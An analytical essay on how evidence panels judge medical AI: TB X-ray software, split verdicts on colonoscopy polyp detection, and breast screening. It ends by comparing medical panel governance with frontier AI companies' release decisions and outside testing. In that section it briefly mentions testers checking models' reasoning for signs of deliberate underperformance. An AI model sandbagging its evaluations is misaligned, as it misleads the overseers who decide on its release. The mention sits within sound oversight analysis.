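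Genki's figures look far better than anything the 2020 panel saw, but most of the difference probably comes from who was studied rather than from better technology. In Ho Chi Minh City, people gave sputum only if a radiologist or another program, qXR, had found something abnormal on their X-ray, and Codlin and colleagues counted everyone else as free of TB. Their healthy group therefore included many people with plainly normal X-rays, who are easy to clear. In the 2020 evaluations, most healthy people had suspicious X-rays. This difference in selection also helped the human readers in Ho Chi Minh City. Ten local clinicians there achieved 84.8% specificity at 79% sensitivity, whereas the expert radiologists in FIND's library achieved 45.6% at 94%.

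A standard that consists of a fixed number is weaker because a program can meet it on one set of X-rays and miss it badly on another. Codlin and colleagues report that WHO's newer target for a highly accurate screening test, which is such a standard, raises the required specificity from 70% to 80%. The useful finding in their Vietnamese study comes from comparing Genki with clinicians on identical images. When Genki's sensitivity was matched to the clinicians', its specificity on digital files was 95.2%, about 10 points higher than theirs. But this comparison depends on only 58 people with TB, far fewer than the 760 in WHO's draft. The researchers also sent the images to Genki's manufacturer, which ran the software and returned the scores, so the images can no longer serve as a secret test of that company's next version.

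### The groups an average hides

An update can raise a program's overall accuracy while making it worse for some of the people it screens. Past TB is the most obvious concern because it can leave scars that resemble active disease. According to the 2026 review, people who have had TB or have chronic lung disease may get high scores when they are well. In people with HIV and in older people, TB can look unusual on an X-ray, so a program may miss it. Screening is often most needed where HIV and past TB are common, and Scott and colleagues (2025) note that chest X-rays already had low specificity in those places.

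WHO's draft calls for enough cases to measure accuracy separately in important groups, and it lists age, sex, race, smoking, obesity, low body weight, past TB, HIV and other illnesses. If a tenth of the people with TB in a study also have HIV, 760 cases include only 76 with HIV. To get 760 with HIV, researchers would need 7,600 people with TB, and if 2% of those screened have TB, they would have to screen 380,000 people. The draft states that its sample size is for a single group but doesn't specify which groups have to reach it.

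In the Vietnamese study, a quarter of participants reported having HIV, but only eight of them had TB, so each case the software missed lowered its measured sensitivity in that group by 12.5 points. A shared library has a large advantage here because its curators can keep adding X-rays from people with both HIV and TB until there are enough to test every later version of the software, which no single manufacturer's trial is likely to do.

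### Who chooses the threshold

Health services adjust thresholds over time. A screening programme in Manila, whose results appeared in August 2026, raised its threshold score from 25 to 28 and then to 32. It found 633 cases of TB among 14,739 people screened, a high yield of 4.3%. Each increase would have reduced the number of laboratory tests at the risk of missing more cases.

A programme can't tell how many TB cases it missed by counting the ones it found. It also has to test some people who scored below the threshold. These tests are expensive, and a small number of them can detect a disastrous threshold but not a mediocre one. Suppose a programme tests 500 randomly chosen people below the threshold and finds no TB. By the usual statistical rule for zero events, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%. If 10,000 people scored below the threshold, up to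 60 of them might have TB.

Better data would not settle which threshold to use. David and colleagues argued in 2024 that setting a threshold is a political choice, though it is usually presented as a technical one. By the estimates in the Ugandan study described earlier, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 in a population of 10,000 with 100 TB cases would find about 11 more people with TB and send about 1,100 more healthy people for testing, or roughly 100 extra tests for each extra case. Whether finding one more case is worth 100 tests depends on the laboratory's budget, what else the money could buy, and how much weight decision-makers give to a person who doesn't yet know they are ill.

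WHO's documents differ on how to set the threshold. The evaluations for the 2021 guideline fixed sensitivity at 90% to avoid missing people with TB, and let specificity vary. The 2024 draft suggests that screening programmes might do better to match the specificity of human readers, because the extra laboratory testing is often "prohibitive" for poor health systems. The 2026 review takes a middle position, calling the threshold a "programmatic decision" that should reflect prevalence, local priorities and testing capacity.

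David and colleagues are right, but that doesn't make the choice arbitrary or calibration a pretence, because local data determine which combinations of missed cases and extra tests are possible. At present, programmes often accept the manufacturer's default setting, and nobody has to defend it. The practical remedy is to state the values behind the choice, as GRADE panels already do next to their recommendations. A programme could publish how many extra tests it will accept to find one more case, and revisit that number whenever the software or the budget changes.

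### Whether anyone's health improves

Everything so far concerns accuracy. WHO does not assess the software's effect on health during prequalification. It leaves that to ministries and programme managers, though it considers studies of health effects when it updates its guidelines.

The best-known randomised evidence is the PROSPECT trial in Malawi, which enrolled 1,462 adults who had come to primary care with a cough. It assigned them at random to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray read by CAD4TB software, with a sputum test for anyone with a high score. Over 56 days, 15 of 497 people in the X-ray group started TB treatment, compared with 5 of 473 in usual care. Among those treated, the median time to starting was 1 day in the X-ray group and 11 days in usual care. At any given time, people in the X-ray group were 2.9 times as likely to start treatment as those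 in usual care (confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87).

That is an encouraging result, but it depends on 20 people. Starting treatment is also a surrogate outcome. It is closer to survival than accuracy is, since untreated TB is often fatal, but the trial didn't show that anybody lived longer, and each group ended with two people whose TB was undiagnosed. PROSPECT compared a package of HIV testing, X-rays, software and prompt sputum tests with ordinary care, so it can't show how much the software contributed or how it compares with a human reader. The trial also used version 5 of CAD4TB, which is at least two versions out of date.

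Newer evidence has not filled the gap. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, research linking the software to survival, lasting cure or quality of life "remains limited", although more of the trials now under way measure outcomes such as time to treatment and whether patients complete it.

A large trial of health outcomes would take years, and the software would change before it finished, but most of the evidence could still apply to later versions. If the trial showed that finding TB earlier with one version saved lives, a later version would only need to find the same kinds of cases at least as well on the same X-rays. Researchers would need to run the long trial once and a short accuracy test for every update. WHO's class recommendation follows this logic, which is sound, but the outcome trial it depends on is missing for TB software.

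The benefit also depends on what happens after the software flags someone. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, the South African study that followed TB patients' households, 23 of 483 people had TB at the start. A single routine sputum sample identified only 7 of them. The researchers found the rest by collecting two or three more samples with a method that helps people cough up sputum. In an ordinary programme, most of the 23 would have tested negative and gone home, however accurately the software read their X-rays, so a better follow-up test would have helped them more than a software update.

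WHO has started trying to improve evidence before it reaches a panel. In October 2026 it published its first guidance for researchers, test developers and funders on how to generate evidence for new TB tests. *WHO says weak studies holding back new TB tests* (Maya, 2026) reports that WHO considered recent studies too weak, incomplete and inconsistent to inform policy. A panel that receives such studies can only lower its rating of the evidence, but researchers who know beforehand which comparisons, patients and outcomes the panel will need can still design a better study.

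## Why panels with the same evidence disagreed about AI in colonoscopy

The WHO panel judged TB screening software on three unpublished evaluations of accuracy. Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy had been tested in 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Three panels considered essentially the same evidence within a few months of one another. One advised against routine use, one advised in favour, and one made no recommendation.

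In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, because some would eventually become cancer. The main precancerous kind is called an adenoma. Endoscopists vary a good deal in how many adenomas they find, and patients of those who find few are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software analyses the video during the procedure and highlights anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides what to do about it.

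### What the trials measured

The trials mostly measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. The rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, according to *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, the position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy.

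The software helped less with finding advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found these in 12.7% of patients when they used the software and 11.5% when they didn't. With the software, they also found harmless polyps in more patients (34.0% against 28.8%), and removing those doesn't benefit the patient.

None of the 44 trials measured cancer or death, and a trial that did would have to be very large. A simulation later estimated that the software would cut the number of people who get bowel cancer within ten years from 82 to 71 per 10,000. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would have to follow about 200,000 people for ten years, and that is more than six times as many people as all 44 trials enrolled together.

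### From polyps to cancers

The panels therefore relied on the simulation. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) modelled groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. The model used the trials to estimate how far the software raises detection, and an observational study of endoscopists to estimate how much cancer a given detection rate prevents.

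The table lists the trial and simulation results with the certainty ratings from the European statement. The simulated figures are for people whose first screening test is a colonoscopy. The statement's text swaps the two figures for deaths, so the figures here follow its table.

| Outcome | Evidence | Without software | With software | Difference | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | Trials | 37 per 100 | 45 per 100 | 8 more per 100 | Low |
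| Adenomas missed | Trials | 35 per 100 | 16 per 100 | 19 fewer per 100 | Moderate |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | Trials | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 more | Moderate |
| Bowel cancer within 10 years | Simulation | 82 per 10,000 | 71 per 10,000 | 11 fewer per 10,000 | Very low |
| Death from bowel cancer within 10 years | Simulation | 15 per 10,000 | 13 per 10,000 | 2 fewer per 10,000 | Low |
| Repeat colonoscopies for surveillance | Simulation | 26 per 100 | 33 per 100 | 635 more people per 10,000 | Low |

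Among 10,000 people, endoscopists using AI would find adenomas in about 800 more, put 635 more under surveillance, and prevent 11 cancers. The estimate of 11 is doubtful, since the 95% interval runs from 43 fewer cancers to 21 more.

The estimate for deaths has a higher rating than the estimate for cancers, which seems odd because the deaths depend on the cancers. The raters were probably judging whether the software makes little or no difference to deaths, and with only 15 deaths per 10,000 to prevent, a large difference is hard to produce. Raters still disagreed. Hassan and colleagues rated every outcome in their simulation as low certainty, while the American panel rated the evidence on cancers and deaths as very low.

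The weakest step in the simulation is the one from adenomas to cancers. Before AI, an endoscopist with a high detection rate was usually one with good technique, who exposed more of the bowel wall and so probably found more growths of every kind. The software only marks what is already on the screen. Clinical experts made this argument to NICE, the body that assesses medical technology for England's health service. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), NICE accepts that the older evidence may not apply to AI. One of the experts said fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. If the extra polyps found with the software are mostly tiny, an increase of 8 percentage points in the detection rate from software could prevent much less cancer than the same increase from better technique.

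The detection rate is a surrogate outcome, and even if it measures an endoscopist's skill well, it may be a poor measure of the value of a product designed to raise it. More trials that measure the same rate can't show how valuable the product is.

The estimated benefit also depends on how long a simulation runs. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* describes an American simulation that started screening at 45 and followed people until death or the age of 100. It estimated 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000, preventing 17 times as many deaths as the ten-year model. Polyps usually take many years to become cancer, so ten years is probably too short to show the full benefit. But if the assumed link between software-found adenomas and cancer is wrong, a lifetime model compounds the error.

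### The three verdicts

The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025) cites the very low certainty of the evidence, the burden of extra surveillance, and costs as reasons. A panel convened by the *BMJ* and MAGIC, a foundation that helps produce guidelines, issued a weak recommendation against routine use (*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, 2025). The European society issued a weak recommendation in favour, after a vote of 13 to 6.

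| | American society | *BMJ* panel | European society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No recommendation | Weak, against routine use | Weak, in favour |
| Patients covered | Adults having a colonoscopy | Adults having one for any reason | Only those having one for screening or surveillance |
| Perspective | Includes costs and resources | Individual patient | Patients who have already decided to have a colonoscopy |
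| What it stressed | The close balance of benefit and burden | Avoiding burdens | The chance of avoiding cancer and death |

### Where the disagreement came from

The evidence explains very little of the disagreement. The AGA and the *BMJ* panel collaborated on the review of the trials, the European society took its evidence tables from the *BMJ* panel, and all three used the same simulation. The evidence did rule out a strong recommendation. The European panel had agreed before it voted that its recommendation would be weak whichever side won.

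Differences in scope explain a little of the disagreement. The *BMJ* panel's advice covers people with symptoms such as bleeding, and the European panel's does not. Leaving them out was the more careful choice, because the simulation modelled only people entering through screening. But the European panel did include people already under surveillance, whom the simulation didn't model either.

The AGA's **perspective** differed from that of the other two panels because it counted costs. Costs are a reason to be less favourable to AI than the *BMJ* panel, yet the AGA was more favourable. It seems to have given more weight to the detection rate, which AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls an "important surrogate outcome".

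Voting procedure also contributed to the disagreement. The European panel could vote only for a weak recommendation for or against the software, so its members couldn't have chosen the American verdict even if most of them preferred it. If four of the 13 had voted the other way, the recommendation would have reversed.

**Values** explain most of the remaining disagreement, as the European ballot shows. Both options described the same evidence. Voting in favour meant putting more weight on possibly avoiding cancer and death, while voting against meant putting more weight on avoiding surveillance, anxiety and the discovery of polyps that would never have caused harm. With 635 extra people under surveillance and 11 cancers prevented, there are about 58 extra people under surveillance for each cancer prevented. Someone who finds that acceptable would vote in favour, provided they believe the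 estimate of 11. If the true number were 4, there would be about 159 extra people under surveillance for each cancer prevented.

The Hospitalist (2025) quotes Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who wasn't on its panel: "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical." That is right, but the panels also disagreed about what patients want, which is a factual question. The European society said that most well-informed patients would favour the software, while the *BMJ* panel advised against it on the assumption that most would not. For people having a screening colonoscopy, at least one of these predictions is wrong. The *BMJ* panel had looked for studies of patients' preferences about the software and found none that were relevant, so both panels guessed. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by showing the figures to a few hundred patients and asking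 them to choose.

The panels also paid too little attention to differences between patients. In many European countries, people have a screening colonoscopy only after a stool test finds blood. For these programmes, Hassan and colleagues estimated just 5 fewer cancers per 10,000 people, but only 82 more people under surveillance, because more than half would have been under surveillance anyway. That is about 16 more people under surveillance for each cancer prevented, instead of 58. The interval again includes no benefit, so the ratio may be meaningless. Still, the European society gave the same advice and quoted the 635 for both kinds of screening, although the trade-off could be quite different.

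### Whether the split counts against the method

A sceptic could say that GRADE is of little use if panels can apply it to the same tables and recommend for, recommend against, or make no recommendation. A manufacturer can quote the European verdict in favour and an insurer the *BMJ*'s verdict against, and both can truthfully say that the panel used GRADE.

The panels disagreed less than their verdicts suggest. All three thought the benefit was small and uncertain and the extra surveillance likely. A weak recommendation for or against still leaves patients a choice, and the *BMJ* panel said that individual decisions may be appropriate where the software is available. Disagreement between the panels is also less surprising because a third of the European panel's 19 voters disagreed with the rest, even though they all had the same tables and the same two ballot options.

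A hospital has to either buy the software or not, and patients can choose it only if the hospital has it. The direction of a weak recommendation therefore matters a great deal when a hospital is deciding whether to buy. Kim's practice has the software at its affiliated hospitals, where doctors can use it for selected patients, but has so far chosen not to install it at its endoscopy centres.

On balance, the split supports GRADE's way of rating evidence but exposes a weakness in the next step, making a recommendation. Without the panels' written ratings and reasons, the dispute would probably have seemed to be about whether the software works. But the panels didn't state how many people under surveillance they would accept for each cancer prevented, so readers can't check whether the recommendations followed from the panels' values.

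### A harm with no row in the table

In August 2025, a few months after the verdicts, a Polish study reported a harm that the panels' tables hadn't included. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that after experienced endoscopists began using the software regularly, they detected fewer adenomas without it than they had before.

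The study took place at four centres already in a randomised trial called ACCEPT. The centres introduced the software in late 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was switched on. Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists who did them had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

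The drop is real, but the software may not have caused it. The study did not randomise the two periods, and Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the second. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with the software. Busier endoscopists might have inspected the bowel faster, and the study had no data on inspection time. The drop was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

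The study's result is harder to interpret because, even with the software switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the endoscopists had achieved before they had any software. They may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, but it seems at least as plausible that a change in patients or workload lowered the second-period rates both with and without the software.

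It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas matter. Endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the change (0.063) as before (0.062), so the ones they missed were probably less dangerous. The sceptics on the panels had seen little value in detecting these small adenomas, and anyone who agrees with them should also give little weight to doctors missing them.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases. Among the seven inexperienced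 endoscopists, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate was 36.3% after the software was removed, but most of that apparent gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which endoscopists had done the examinations.

The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so any habit they had of relying on it could have faded. The Norwegian measure excluded the smallest polyps. The trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that interval corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

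Trials like the 44 were poorly suited to detecting this harm because they randomised patients and compared the groups' results. Deskilling affects how doctors examine any patient without the software, including patients in the control group. If the control group's detection rate falls as a result, the fall looks like a benefit of the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this inflated earlier results. In their own data, the detection rate with the software was 2.9 percentage points higher than in examinations without it during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in examinations before its introduction. The size of any effect on the 44 trials is unknown, and would depend on how long each trial's endoscopists had been using the software.

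The evidence tables covered the outcomes that the trials measured. The European panel's list included bleeding, perforation and the length of the examination, but not how doctors perform without the software, even though the European society had warned about deskilling in a 2019 guideline. GRADE allows a panel to list an outcome that nobody has studied and leave the row empty, which would at least have shown researchers what to measure. The Polish study could now fill that row, but its evidence would probably be rated very low certainty because the study is observational and has a serious risk of bias. A better study would randomise endoscopists or whole centres to use the software or not, then compare how well they perform without it.

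### What has changed since

Two of the three verdicts came from "living" guidelines, which panels are supposed to revise as evidence arrives. The AGA planned to update its guideline within one or two years. The *BMJ* panel said it would update its own if new data substantially altered its conclusions or provided more information about patients' values. A recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, still describes current guidance as giving no definitive recommendation, which suggests that the AGA had not yet changed its verdict.

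The new trials give little reason for a change because they mostly repeat the old measurements. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients, again to compare detection rates. The more informative new trials suggest that the software adds little where endoscopists are already good. In one, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the detection rate was 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without. The software did help endoscopists find sessile serrated lesions in more patients (9.0% against 6.0%). These flat growths are easy to miss and can also become cancer. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain only among people with a positive stool test. The gain came from tiny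 adenomas and led to more frequent surveillance.

NICE added a fourth verdict in March 2026. It allowed hospitals to use six products for four years while the companies gather more evidence, and asked for more research on four others. It assessed each product separately and found that none produced a statistically significant increase in the detection of advanced adenomas. The 44 trials together had shown a small but significant increase, so NICE may have found none only because there was less data on each product. Its analysts estimated that each product had about a 50% chance of being worth its cost. Its committee also discussed deskilling, but decided that it couldn't draw a strong conclusion from studies designed for other purposes.

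### The same question in breast screening

Panels have also considered AI that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, contain two recommendations on AI. The first "suggests to not use" a single reader supported by AI in place of two readers without it. The second suggests that programmes with two readers give them AI support. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.

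The two recommendations are opposite, despite having the same level of certainty, because they compare different uses of the software. One would have it replace one of the two radiologists, and the other would add it while keeping both. A panel that is unsure how well the software works can reasonably be more willing to add it than to let it replace someone, although adding it doesn't save labour, and saving labour is a large part of its appeal.

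The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Its software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The control group had the usual two readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% less reading.

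Taken alone, the 29% increase in detected cancers has the same weakness as the adenoma detection rate, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. But MASAI also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. These are a much better surrogate because their number would not fall if the software found only harmless cancers.

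The final MASAI results, published in January 2026, show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI therefore met the trial's test for being no worse than two readers, but the trial didn't show that it was better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction wasn't statistically significant. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging but uncertain. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

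On its page six months later, the European Commission still advised against a single reader with AI and still rated the evidence as very low. MASAI doesn't directly refute that advice, because its highest-scoring mammograms had two readers. But most of the labour saving came from giving the rest only one, and a panel would now find "very low" hard to defend. It might lower the trial's rating once because the confidence interval includes an 18% increase in interval cancers, and again because the trial tested a mixture of single and double reading. That would leave the rating at low.

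The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7. In a Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old one.

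## Who sits on the panel and who may vote

Nineteen votes decided the European endoscopy society's advice on polyp-detection software. When evidence is thin, a recommendation can depend on whom the organisers invited. Medicine therefore has rules about who may join a panel, who may vote and who must leave the room. At frontier AI companies, the people who decide on a release are mostly company executives.

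### How WHO builds a panel

WHO adopted its current rules after a critical review. For *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (2007), Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim interviewed department directors at WHO's headquarters and read a sample of its guidelines. They found that WHO rarely used systematic reviews and that its departments relied heavily on specialists in the disease, with little input from methodologists or the people affected by the advice. WHO set up a Guidelines Review Committee the same year, and departments now need the committee's approval to publish a guideline.

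WHO's *Handbook for Guideline Development* (2014) divides the work among several groups. WHO staff choose the topic, commission the evidence and select the panel. A separate team reviews the studies, and a methodologist who knows GRADE helps the panel use the evidence. The panel includes clinicians, programme managers and people affected by the disease. Outside reviewers check the draft for errors and unclear wording, but they can't change the recommendations.

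Separating the people who review the evidence from those who make the recommendations makes it harder for someone who wants a particular recommendation to choose the studies that support it. WHO took this approach for new TB tests in 2025. It commissioned reviews of the tests' accuracy, their costs, their effects on patients and users' views of them, and a panel then met for five days in November to draft recommendations. The separation isn't always complete. Three people who coauthored FIND's analysis also sat on the 2020 TB software panel.

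The reform probably improved how WHO gathers evidence more than how its panels use it, since the panels kept making strong recommendations on weak evidence.

### Consensus and voting

The 2025 TB panel reached all its decisions by discussion and consensus. This process encourages members to answer one another's objections, but readers can't tell whether everyone agreed readily or a few members gave up arguing.

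The group behind the European Commission's breast screening guidelines also aims for consensus, but has voting rules for when members can't agree. *Rules of Procedure of the ECIBC Working Group and Topic-Specific Groups* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) requires a simple majority to recommend for or against something, and 80% to make the recommendation strong. The chair and vice-chair normally abstain, but may vote to break a tie. Members who abstain or are outvoted can have their reasons recorded.

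These rules are mostly good because they let a narrow majority give advice but not present it as something nearly everyone should follow. The odd one is that if a vote on strength falls short of 80%, the group must meet again "to ensure that the qualified majority is reached". Missing that threshold seems a good reason to call the recommendation conditional, and further meetings put pressure on the minority to give in.

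The Joint Research Centre must also involve patients or carers. Members declare their interests every year and again before each meeting, and the centre publishes the declarations. It can bar a member with a conflict of interest from the vote, the discussion or the group.

### The European endoscopy panel

In November 2024, the endoscopy society asked its members to apply to join the panel. According to *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, 94 applied, and the society chose 23 people from 15 countries. Only people without a financial interest in organisations associated with the software could vote, so the society let three opinion leaders with such ties join without a vote. One of the 20 voting members didn't take part, and the other 19 split 13 to 6 in an anonymous online ballot.

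The three missing votes couldn't have changed the result, since the count would have been 13 to 9 even if all three had gone against the software. But the three had joined the panel's discussion of the evidence the day before, and nobody can know how many members they persuaded. People who have worked with manufacturers often know a product's weaknesses well, so a panel could question them as witnesses and then deliberate without them.

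The exclusions also look incomplete. Four of the statement's authors declared ties to companies that make endoscopy equipment, including companies that sell this kind of software, but only three panel members lost their vote. The society may have judged the fourth person's ties irrelevant, but the statement doesn't include a reason for the difference.

A more serious weakness is that every applicant had to be a society member with expertise in colonoscopy. The panel therefore had no seats for patients, although its recommendation depended on a guess about what patients want. Endoscopists also share an interest that a declaration of company payments doesn't capture. The society had spent a decade promoting higher adenoma detection rates, and the software's main proven effect is to raise them.

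### Whether financial ties change the advice

The evidence suggests that panels with financial ties are somewhat more likely to favour products. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) pooled studies that compared documents by authors with and without such ties. Guidelines by authors with ties were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, which includes no effect. Results for advisory committee reports were similar. When opinion pieces and narrative reviews were added, the combined ratio was again 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44. At that ratio, if 50 in 100 documents by authors without ties favoured a product, about 63 in 100 by authors with ties would.

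These studies can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. Either way, a panel full of a company's consultants is more likely to favour what the company sells, so the difference hardly matters to someone choosing a panel.

### Who decides on a frontier release

A frontier developer profits from the product it is judging, which by medicine's standards is the largest possible conflict of interest. Written safeguards against this are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, while OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. Only Anthropic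 had a clearly defined executive risk officer, and seven companies had no provision for internal audit of AI risks.

In the same study, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good ways of governing risk already exist but companies haven't adopted them, whereas good ways of measuring frontier AI risk may still have to be invented. If so, the rules for building a panel should be among the easier things to borrow from medicine. But the scores only measure what companies have promised to do. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits, but such promises may be easier to make for companies whose models are further from the frontier.

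Several frameworks have changed since that study. The table sets the three leading developers' arrangements beside WHO's.

| | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | A separate review team | The panel | The Guidelines Review Committee can withhold approval | Reviewers comment on the draft |
| Anthropic | Staff experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust must approve in some cases | Required in some cases |
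| OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A committee of the board | Optional |
| Google DeepMind | Staff | Unclear | Unclear | No formal audit |

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The same officer also oversees and interprets the policy.

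Anthropic usually tells its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the decision after it is made. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust at its start as five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would come to elect most of its board. The trustees are the closest thing Anthropic has to panel members without a stake, but they normally have no vote on a Risk Report.

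However, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. A second check is sensible here because every company can make that argument about the others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also let Anthropic say publicly that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

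OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company and recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

On paper, that committee is the strongest internal check at any of the three companies. It belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its only duty is to the nonprofit's mission. But its role is only to review decisions that leadership makes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to halt a release.

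OpenAI's arrangements are also changing. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after a model came close to its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI told reporters that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). WHO publishes the names of its panel members, so a similar dispute about one of its panels would be easy to settle. By November, OpenAI required a model to pass one review before staff could use it and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

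The Google DeepMind framework that Stelling and colleagues read referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The Future of Life Institute also found the lines of authority unclear, and urged the company to appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit.

None of the three companies has an equivalent of the patient on a medical panel. The people who would suffer most from a catastrophic mistake, many of whom may never use the model, have no vote. The companies also don't publish vote counts or minority opinions, so the public may learn of dissent only from a worried employee. Protecting these employees therefore matters more than it would at WHO. The index found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic also promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and not to use non-disparagement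 agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

### What outsiders may see

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some frontier models before release. It does so by agreement with the developers, and it can't veto a release.

Some outside testers get considerable access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes organisations that tested its models for cyber and biological risks with the safeguards switched off, which shows what a model can do if someone gets around them. Several others could read the model's reasoning and look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. But outside advice remains optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says only that the company "may" seek it.

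Timing and money also limit the testers' independence. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers. In the 2025 scoring, none of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A WHO panel would have good reason to worry about publication bias if a manufacturer chose the researchers, paid them and could withhold their results.

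Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are stricter than the endoscopy society's. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have relatives, partners or housemates there. The trust approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers get an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the company's redactions were justified. However, Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the trust asks, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

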